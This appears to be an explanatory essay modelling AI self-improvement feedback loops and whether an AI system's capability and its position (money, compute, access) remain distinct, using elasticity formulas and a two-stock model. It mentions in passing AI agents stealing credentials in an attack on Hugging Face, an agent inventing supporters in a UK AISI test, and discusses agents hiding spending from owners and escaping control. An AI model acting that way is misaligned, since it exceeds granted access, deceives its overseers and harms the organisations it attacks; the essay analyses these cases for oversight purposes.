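Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. It doubles when researchers find a way to reach the same level with half the computation. Past improvements may speed up new ones by giving researchers better methods to build on, but they also use up the easy ideas. For this effect alone to accelerate progress, a 1% gain in efficiency would have to raise the rate of new improvements by more than 1%. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the increase has been well below 1%.

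AI adds what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop. Greater efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find further improvements. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. For example, if 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.4%, and 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.5%, then 1% more efficiency speeds up research by:

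0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2%

One weak link is therefore enough to make the whole loop weak.

Capability also raises output, which can mean a country's GDP or a company's revenue. Output funds data and computing power for training, experiments and inference. Training compute and data directly make the next model more capable. Experimental compute lets researchers test more ideas, and inference compute runs the AI systems that help them.

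The table gives each link a letter and an invented value.

| Effect of 1% more of this | On this | Symbol | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing efficiency | Research progress | a | 0.5% |
| Capability | Research progress | b | 0.5% |
| Experimental compute | Research progress | e | 0.5% |
| Inference compute | Research progress | k | 0.25% |
| Efficiency | Capability | f | 0.4% |
| Training compute | Capability | t | 0.4% |
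| Data | Capability | d | 0.2% |
| Capability | Output | y | 0.6% |

Here, research progress means the rate at which efficiency improves. Progress accelerates by itself if:

b × f / (1 − a) + y × (t + d) + f × y × (e + k) / (1 − a) > 1

Dividing by 1 − a accounts for the effect of past improvements. When a is 0.5, a permanent 1% boost to research from some other source eventually raises efficiency by 2%. With the invented values, the terms are:

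- Core loop: 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.40
- Output that pays for training compute and data: 0.6 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.36
- Output that pays for experiments and inference: 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.36

The sum is 1.12, so progress would accelerate. If greater capability had no effect on output, only the core loop's 0.40 would remain, and growth would slow unless something else were added, such as more researchers. The economic loops alone add up to 0.72, which is also below the 1 needed for acceleration. With the other values unchanged, the sum exceeds 1 when 1% more capability raises output by more than 0.5%.

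### What the economic loops depend on

The formula assumes that a 1% rise in output leads to 1% more investment in data and in each use of computing power. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its revenue grew 14.05-fold and its computing costs 3.84-fold. The elasticity of computing costs with respect to revenue was therefore:

ln 3.84 / ln 14.05 ≈ 0.51

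If investment in data and computing power responded only this much, the economic terms in the example would shrink from 0.72 to about 0.37, and the sum would be 0.77, too low for acceleration. But one year at one company is a poor guide to the long run. Anthropic's computing costs were well above its revenue in 2025 because investors had paid in advance, so revenue had to grow faster than computing costs to catch up. The contracts it has signed since suggest that its computing costs will keep rising steeply.

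The effect of capability on output also differs between a single company and the whole economy. A company with the best model can win customers from its rivals, so its revenue may grow much faster than the economy. The companies can't all do this at once, and if they all buy more chips, they may drive up the price.

AI's measured effect on the whole economy is still small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. If AI added so little to output, the economy could not pay for computing power that triples every year.

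*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) similarly concludes, from a mathematical model, that reinvested capital leads to runaway growth only if doubling the capital more than doubles the returns. The company must also start above a critical amount of capital, because below it running costs and wear use up the returns. The paper adds that power supply, cooling and data transfer limit growth however much money is available.

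Even if the sum for the economic loops is above 1, meaning that growth speeds up, they could take decades to have a dramatic effect, because each round may involve a share sale and a construction project. A better training method can go into the next model without either. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the economic loops to be slower, so they use real data only for the core loop. They point out that if progress keeps requiring more computing power, even small obstacles to selling new models will reduce the revenue that pays for that computing power.

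### How strong the core loop is

To estimate the core loop, Cunningham and colleagues combine all research inputs into one measure of research effort. The loop then has three parts: how strongly efficiency responds to research effort, how strongly capability responds to efficiency, and how strongly research effort responds to capability.

One estimate of how strongly efficiency responds to research effort compares their growth rates. Efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and so have the number of researchers and the computing power used for experiments, which gives a ratio of about 1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures model capability, tripling a model's efficiency adds about seven points. For progress to accelerate by itself, each additional point would then have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet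 the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

The best evidence they have on the actual gain is a survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is:

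4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9% per point

The core loop therefore seems to have a little over half the strength it would need. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and research as a whole speeds up less than its staff do.

The required 15% is uncertain too. It depends on how fast efficiency and research inputs have grown, and published estimates of efficiency growth differ widely.

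| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research inputs | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |

The 10-fold figure is the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and it would put the requirement below the 9% from the survey. The 5-fold growth in inputs is a made-up figure, but inputs may well have grown faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less.

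Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using spending instead of surveys to estimate the gain. Research implies that one index point is worth as much as 16% to 35% more AI researchers of the same quality. How much this adds to total research effort depends on the share of the budget spent on running them. If that share is 10%, one point adds about 1.5% to 3%. For one point to add 15%, the share would have to be at least half, and with the lowest estimate even the whole budget would fall just short. This suggests a much weaker loop than the survey does, but the underlying research dates from 2023, before coding agents were common.

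The loop is probably getting stronger, since the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. The October polls of Anthropic's staff are weak evidence in the same direction, since the reported productivity gain had doubled since Mythos 5. If the strongest internal model is less than five index points better than Mythos 5, this doubling amounts to more than 15% per point, at least in staff productivity.

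Even a strong core loop could stop working. AI might speed up only some kinds of research, and the gains from those may be limited. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, further work can at most double its speed. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms but not at the work most customers pay for, in which case research would accelerate without revenue growing any faster.

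The core loop may also depend on the economic loops. Some evidence suggests that many algorithmic improvements work well only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they outpace training compute. A company in that situation would still have to wait for the next data centre even if it automated all its research.

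### From users to data

Customers can also improve a model by using it, since their requests and corrections may become training data. Sharp and colleagues describe a loop in which better agents attract more users, who produce more data for the next agents, so smaller rivals may never catch up.

In the invented example, this loop is much weaker than the others. If more output leads to proportionally more data, the loop's own strength is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The true value could be much higher, because there are hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data and researchers disagree about how much data matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite one author who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and an earlier study that suggests data won't become a bottleneck.

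Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue even though OpenAI has the most users, which suggests that having the most user data is not a decisive advantage. OpenAI has about 100 million paying customers, who make up 8.5% of its weekly users, implying a total of nearly 1.2 billion. About 85% of Anthropic's sales go to businesses, and the data from a programmer who corrects an agent's work all day may be worth more than the data from many casual conversations.

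OpenAI's gains and losses on OpenRouter also show that customers who can easily switch don't wait for a company to improve its models with the data it has collected. The loop would be stronger where switching is difficult, for example when an agent has learned how a customer's business works and the customer can't move the agent's notes to another provider.

### What the company holds

In all these loops, the company holds the position rather than the model. When Anthropic retires a model, that model's customers and processors go to the next one. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*, Anthropic's founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects most of the board.

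Suppliers also gain a lot, because much of what customers pay for AI goes to cloud and chip companies, which keep the buildings and processors when a contract ends. Anthropic's current contract with Google ends in July 2033. By then, Anthropic will have paid about $114.5 billion and may own none of the hardware.

These contracts also make Anthropic's position more fragile, because it has to pay for most of its reserved computing power even if customers leave. When sales are growing, the contracts secure the processors for the next model. But if a model disappoints, as GPT-6.2 did, a company with such contracts has to pay the same bills from lower revenue, and investors may be less willing to help at that point.

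According to thezvi, Anthropic's business plan depends on having AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic's prospectus also warns that this could make its models advance faster than its safety measures. By Anthropic's own index, Claude already leads about a quarter of the research, but people still decide which contracts to sign and how to divide the processors. If people handed those decisions to a model, the model would control a budget thousands of times larger than anything an AI agent is known to have stolen.

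## Whether capability and position stay distinct over long periods

Suppose an AI company let a model sign its contracts and allocate its processors. The model would use money earned by earlier models to train a successor, which would earn money to train the next one. After ten years, it might be impossible to tell whether the system was strong because of its skill or because of the resources it held, in which case capability and position would no longer be distinct.

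### The case for collapse

Capability and position are each largely the product of the other. The company bought its processors with revenue from capable models, which had been trained on earlier processors. A highly capable model that started with no resources and a mediocre one that started with a huge budget might therefore end up looking the same, so their later strength wouldn't show what each started with.

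The parts of a system can also become harder to separate over time. Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a harness that turns the model's output into actions, and a scaffold that supplies tools and memory. If a company trains each new model to work with its own harness and scaffold, an evaluator can't easily measure the model alone. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the software around a model can affect its results. An evaluator has to choose some standard set of resources, and a different choice might reverse the ranking of two systems.

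These arguments support different conclusions. The weaker one is that nobody can tell from a system's present state how it began, though its capability and position would still be separate quantities to measure. The stronger one is that only one quantity remains, which an observer could call strength or power.

### A model with two stocks

A small mathematical model can test both conclusions. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let P be a system's position and C its capability, measured with a standard set of resources so that servers count only as position. Each month:

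change in P = aC − mP

change in C = bP − nC

| Symbol | Meaning | Monthly value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Position gained per unit of capability | 0.5 |
| b | Capability gained per unit of position | 0.1 |
| m | Loss rate of position | 0.3 |
| n | Loss rate of capability | 0.05 |

A system loses position when an owner revokes its access or when it spends its money, so the loss rate of position, m, is fairly high. Weights don't wear out, but a skill loses value once rivals or defenders overtake it. Because losses happen continuously, a monthly rate of 0.3 means that a unit of position lasts 1/0.3, or about 3.3 months, on average, while a unit of capability lasts 20 months.

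Over those 20 months, one unit of capability produces 10 units of position. Each of these produces a third of a unit of capability before it disappears. One unit of capability therefore leads to about 3.3 new ones:

ab / (mn) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.05) ≈ 3.3

Both stocks grow in the long run only if this number is above 1, that is, if ab exceeds mn. A population of self-copying agents must meet a similar condition.

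With the other values unchanged, both stocks shrink if m exceeds 1.0, which means that access lasts less than a month on average. The thief who used METR's key and the agents at Hugging Face both lost their access in less than a month. A system that always lost its position that quickly could not keep growing at these conversion rates.

To find the growth rate, suppose that both stocks grow at the same rate g. The first equation then gives C/P = (g + m)/a, and the second gives C/P = b/(g + n). Both can hold only if (g + m)(g + n) = ab, and the larger solution is:

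g = [√((m − n)² + 4ab) − (m + n)] / 2 ≈ 0.081

The system grows by about 8% a month, and C/P settles near 0.76. The equation's other solution is −0.43. Any starting mix is the sum of a part that already has the final ratio and grows at 8% a month, and a part that shrinks at 43% a month. The shrinking part contains everything that was unusual about the starting mix. Compared with the growing part, it halves every:

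ln 2 / √((m − n)² + 4ab) ≈ 1.35 months

The table follows two systems, one that starts with only position, in the form of wealth, and one that starts with only capability.

| Month | Rich system: position | Rich system: capability | Skilled system: position | Skilled system: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| 1 | 76 | 8 | 11 | 26 |
| 3 | 53 | 20 | 26 | 27 |
| 6 | 47 | 30 | 40 | 32 |
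| 12 | 68 | 52 | 68 | 52 |

The skilled system needs only 26 units to keep up because, in the long run, each starting unit of capability produces as much as (g + m)/b, or about 3.8, starting units of position do. After a year, the two systems differ by less than 1% in either stock. No existing measurement of AI capability is nearly that precise, so an observer who saw only the final numbers couldn't tell which system had started rich.

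This supports the argument about lost history, at least for systems that convert this quickly. If all four rates were ten times lower, the influence of the starting mix would take 13.5 months to halve. An AI company that waits a year or more for a data centre is probably closer to the slower case.

Capability has no natural unit, and measuring it in a different one would change the 0.76 and the 3.8, but not the growth rate, the 1.35 months or the condition for growth.

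### What remains after the stocks have mixed

Over long periods, two systems that started with different mixes of capability and position can end up with nearly the same mix, yet still differ enormously in how much of both they have because one started with more. A system that starts with twice as much of both as another always has twice as much.

The history is lost only to an observer who has nothing but the present numbers. An observer who also has old test results and accounts does not have to infer the starting point from the present state. Anthropic's published accounts and the logs of July's attack on Hugging Face both preserve such a history.

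The stronger conclusion fails in the model, because capability and position still respond differently when somebody removes part of them. In a system that has settled at 100 units of position and 76 of capability, capability makes up about three quarters of what determines the system's future size, since each unit of capability counts 3.8 times as much as a unit of position.

| What the system loses | Reduction in long-run size | Growth time needed to make it up |
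|---|---|---|
| Half its position | 13% | 1.7 months |
| Half its capability | 37% | 5.7 months |

Seizing half of this system's money and servers would set it back by less than two months, while making its access expire faster could stop its growth altogether. A court choosing between these measures would need to know more than the system's total strength, including how quickly each stock disappears.

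### The price of conversion

The equations use a fixed conversion rate, but sociologists have long studied how much effort conversion can take and how uncertain it can be. Bourdieu's *Forms of Capital* distinguishes three kinds of capital. Economic capital is money and property. Cultural capital includes knowledge, cultivated tastes and educational qualifications, and social capital is the help a person can get through connections.

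Money buys some things immediately, but turning it into a friend's loyalty takes time. A person who wants a favour may need a relationship that both sides have kept up for years, apparently for its own sake. A family's money also becomes a child's education only after years in which the child doesn't have to earn a living. The return may come late or never, because friends can be ungrateful and students can fail.

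Bourdieu also argued that transfers which hide their economic side tend to lose more value. An heir receives shares openly and can sell them. An expensive upbringing gives a child an advantage that looks like natural talent, but the child still has to pass the exams and can't sell the diploma. Stolen AI accounts also sell at a large discount, though probably just because the AI company may block them at any time.

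Bourdieu held that economic capital is at the root of the other kinds of capital, but that they are not entirely reducible to it. Cultural capital has its particular effect only while people don't see the money behind it. For example, an art critic loses authority once readers suspect that a dealer paid for the reviews. This is a good reply to the argument from history, because two things can have a common origin and still work differently.

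The comparison with AI fails for skill, because an AI model's skill can be copied. In Bourdieu's account, cultural capital in its basic form is part of a person. People have to acquire it themselves, they can't hand it over in an instant, and it dies with them. An AI model's weights are a file, so their holder can copy them onto new machines, and the skill survives the deletion of any one copy. An employer who wants an engineer's skill has to keep the engineer willing to work, while a company that owns the weights can run as many copies as its processors allow.

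Bourdieu also claimed that a gain in one area always means a loss in another, and that labour time is the common measure of both. That doesn't fit the two-stock model, in which capability produces position without being used up. An AI system that negotiates a thousand deals is as skilled afterwards as before. It uses electricity and processor time, but the amount each deal uses bears little relation to the labour that went into training. Bourdieu's claim applies better to an AI's social capital than to its skill, since an agent that invents supporters, as one did in UK AISI's test, still has to earn trust.

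### Resources that work in only one place

Political scientists have studied the related problem of why countries with great resources often fail to get their way. Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, called this the "paradox of unrealized power" and compared two explanations. One is that the country used its resources badly, like a card player who plays a good hand poorly. The other is that its resources were suited to a different purpose, like a hand that would be excellent in bridge when the game is poker.

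Baldwin thought analysts relied too much on the idea of bad play. To say whether something is a resource, they have to specify who is trying to get whom to do what. Nuclear-armed bombers may deter an attack on a country, but they don't win over people in a distant country. The wrong resource can even do harm. For example, a candidate for mayor who threatened voters with a nuclear attack would certainly lose.

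Both explanations fit cases involving AI agents. The Kimi K3 agent that kept buying stock it could not sell had useful money and spent it badly. The agents at Hugging Face were more like the bridge player, because their administrator rights did not help them with their test. Access can also become a liability, as it did when those agents left behind files and credentials that investigators used to connect the attack with OpenAI.

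The rate at which position converts into capability depends on what the system holds and what it is trying to do. A million dollars and administrator rights at a bakery might both count as position, but only the money will pay for a training run. This is a problem for the two-stock model, which adds all kinds of position together in P and gives them one conversion rate, b.

Political scientists call a resource fungible if it works in many situations. Baldwin expected money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises to be highly fungible. But he thought no political resource was nearly as fungible as money is in economic life, where the owner of an oil field can fairly easily exchange it for a factory.

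Nye (1990), in *Soft Power*, described world politics as a set of games at different tables, where players can move their winnings from one table to another but often lose much of the value. He thought the losses had grown over time. In the eighteenth century, a king with a full treasury could buy infantry, conquer provinces and tax them to refill the treasury. Frederick II of Prussia followed this strategy when he seized Silesia from Austria in 1740.

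Nye thought that by 1990 great powers usually found conquest too costly and dangerous as a way to get rich. Turning money into weapons could also be counterproductive. Japan could easily have afforded a large nuclear force, but the reaction at home and abroad might have left it less able to achieve its aims.

*The Future of Power* (Nye and Myers, 2011), the transcript of a public talk, compares power to a three-level chessboard instead of card tables. On the military level, the United States was the only superpower. On the economic level, several countries and Europe shared power. On the third level, which covered terrorism, pandemics and money flows across borders, nobody was in charge.

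Nye argued that if countries could freely convert military power into other kinds of power, a ranking by military strength would also predict the results of economic disputes. Similarly, if capability and position were one quantity, different rankings of AI companies should agree. In 2026 they disagreed, as OpenAI had the most users but Anthropic had more revenue. OpenAI's share of business spending on OpenRouter also fell sharply within about three months, while its contracts for computing power ran for years.

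If companies rank differently on capability than on position, that is evidence that the two aren't a single quantity, but it doesn't show that the starting mix still matters. In the two-stock model, companies with different conversion and loss rates settle at different ratios of capability to position, so the two rankings can disagree long after the starting mix has stopped having an influence.

Baldwin and Nye were mainly concerned with influence, where one party gets another to do something. But an AI agent on a stolen server can use the processors without influencing anyone. Computing power is also more fungible than most of what states possess, because the same processors can often be used to serve customers, write code or run experiments. An AI company that reinvests its revenue resembles Frederick's treasury more than a modern great power. The work on low fungibility applies better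 to permissions and public trust, which are hard to use outside the setting where the system gained them.

The distinction between capability and position would most plausibly disappear for a system whose position consists of money and computing power. A system whose position depends on one government's trust or on access to one company can't easily turn that position into anything else.

### Interruptions and changes in the loss rate

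The two stocks stay close to a fixed ratio only while conversion continues. Suppose a court order stops conversion completely for six months by freezing the system's accounts and forbidding further training. At the model's loss rates, the system would keep 74% of its capability but only 17% of its position. C/P would rise from 0.76 to about 3.4, making the difference between the stocks obvious again.

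How long access lasts also affects how much capability is worth compared with position. The table changes only m and keeps the other values.

| Average time that position lasts | Growth per month | Long-run value of one unit of capability, in units of position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 15% | 2.5 |
| 3.3 months | 8% | 3.8 |
| 1.7 months | 3% | 6.3 |
| 1 month | 0% | 10 |
| 3 weeks | −1.5% | 14 |

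A mediocre system with a good position can do well where access lasts for months. If owners revoke access quickly, the system gets little from any one account and depends more on its ability to get the next, so a defender who shortens the life of stolen credentials should expect the remaining attackers to be more skilled.

Capability can also be lost faster than position, the reverse of the example. Anthropic's computing contracts run for years, while a lead in model quality may last only until a rival's next launch. For such a company, capability's loss rate n could be higher than position's loss rate m, and having the contracts might matter more than having the best model this month.

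### Who could separate them

The model treats P and C as belonging to the same system, but an agent's owner usually holds the money. Suppose the owner spends only a share s of the available position on making the agent more capable. The conversion rate then falls from b to sb, and growth requires:

s > mn / (ab) = 0.3

If the owner reinvests less than 30% of what the example assumes, growth stops, even though the agent is as skilled as before. The owner can also replace the agent and keep everything it earned. As long as somebody can do that, capability and position are separate in practice.

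Delegation makes it harder to keep capability and position distinct. Bourdieu pointed out that a representative can use the power a group has handed over against that group. An agent that manages a company's accounts could do something similar, for example by hiding how it spends the money. The owners might still have the legal right to dismiss it but lack the information or staff to do so safely.

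Who could intervene also depends on where agents operate. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system. In the second, several organisations share a platform under common rules, and each has less control. The third is the open internet, which has no central authority, so any control has to come from many separate parties. An agent there might keep both its copies and its accounts beyond any single owner's control, so nobody could easily remove one and leave the other in place.

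Reid and colleagues also warn that a population of agents may acquire collective capabilities that no individual agent has. These are difficult to classify as either capability or position. At Hugging Face, for example, the agents needed a message board to divide up research, so their effective capability depended on their position.

### Thresholds and delays

In the two-stock model, half as much position always produces half as much capability, but real conversions often require a minimum. At Anthropic and OpenAI, an agent needs two approvals to reach the model weights, and one approval gives it no access. Similarly, a company can't sell a half-trained model for half the price of a leading one.

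A threshold can make the effect of the starting mix permanent. Suppose that a system with less than 40 units of position can't convert it into capability, because the smallest useful training run requires that much. The rich system in the earlier table never falls below about 47 units, so it grows exactly as before. The skilled system's position now peaks at 31 units after about seven months, and then the system loses both stocks. Without the threshold, the two systems would have been nearly identical after a year.

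A minimum capability requirement can reverse the result. If a system needs at least 25 units of capability before it can gain any position, the skilled system grows as before. The rich system uses up its money while it learns, reaches about 23 units of capability and then declines. In each case, an observer who ignored the starting mix of capability and position would have predicted the same future for both systems.

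Delays slow the mixing down. Suppose that position spent today takes 12 months to become capability, as it might if the company has to build a data centre. The long-run growth rate then has to satisfy:

(g + m)(g + n) = ab × e^(−12g)

The solution is about 4% a month, half the earlier rate. The influence of the starting mix takes about six months to halve instead of 1.35 months, and the ratio swings above and below its final value while settling. At the slower rates realistic for a large company, the mixing could take many years.

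The conversion rates can also change as the system grows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that the links in its model may weaken when one input becomes scarce. If AI can do only part of the research, for example because it lacks a good researcher's taste, the part left to humans increasingly limits overall progress. An acceleration at one moment therefore may not continue. The two-stock model's fixed rates lead to steady exponential growth, so it can't produce an acceleration or show whether the elasticities for AI companies are high enough for one.

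Fixed rates also leave out competition, which reduces what each additional unit brings in. Two systems that want the same customers or processors can't both grow at 8% a month forever. If the first has already signed long-term contracts, the second may never reach the ratio it would have reached alone. The starting mix would then still affect who holds the contracts, even if the two systems were equally skilled.

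### Decisions before the stocks have mixed

People make many decisions about AI systems long before the influence of the starting mix has faded. The agents at Hugging Face had about two and a half days between obtaining internal credentials and losing their access. At the rates in the example, the influence of a starting mix falls by only about 4% in that time. On the first day, a security team needs to know both what the intruder can already reach and what it is skilled enough to reach next. These call for different responses, because revoking a key removes the access it gave, but a skilled intruder may find another key.

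A model has hardly any position before release, so a developer testing it has to judge what it could do with the customers, tools and permissions it is about to get. A bank that connects an agent to its payment system knows exactly what access it is granting, but may know little about how the agent will use it. A single estimate of the system's overall strength would hide the part that the developer or the bank can still control.

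Even if capability and position become hard to tell apart only slowly, people may not have time to act, because Kokotajlo's point of no return can come while a system still has only one of them. A regulator who waited until a system was both highly capable and well established might be too late to make the useful choices, such as which permissions to give it first or whether to allow its first large computing contract. The distinction can also matter again later. If a company that had run the loop for ten years went bankrupt, one buyer might get its processors and another its model weights.
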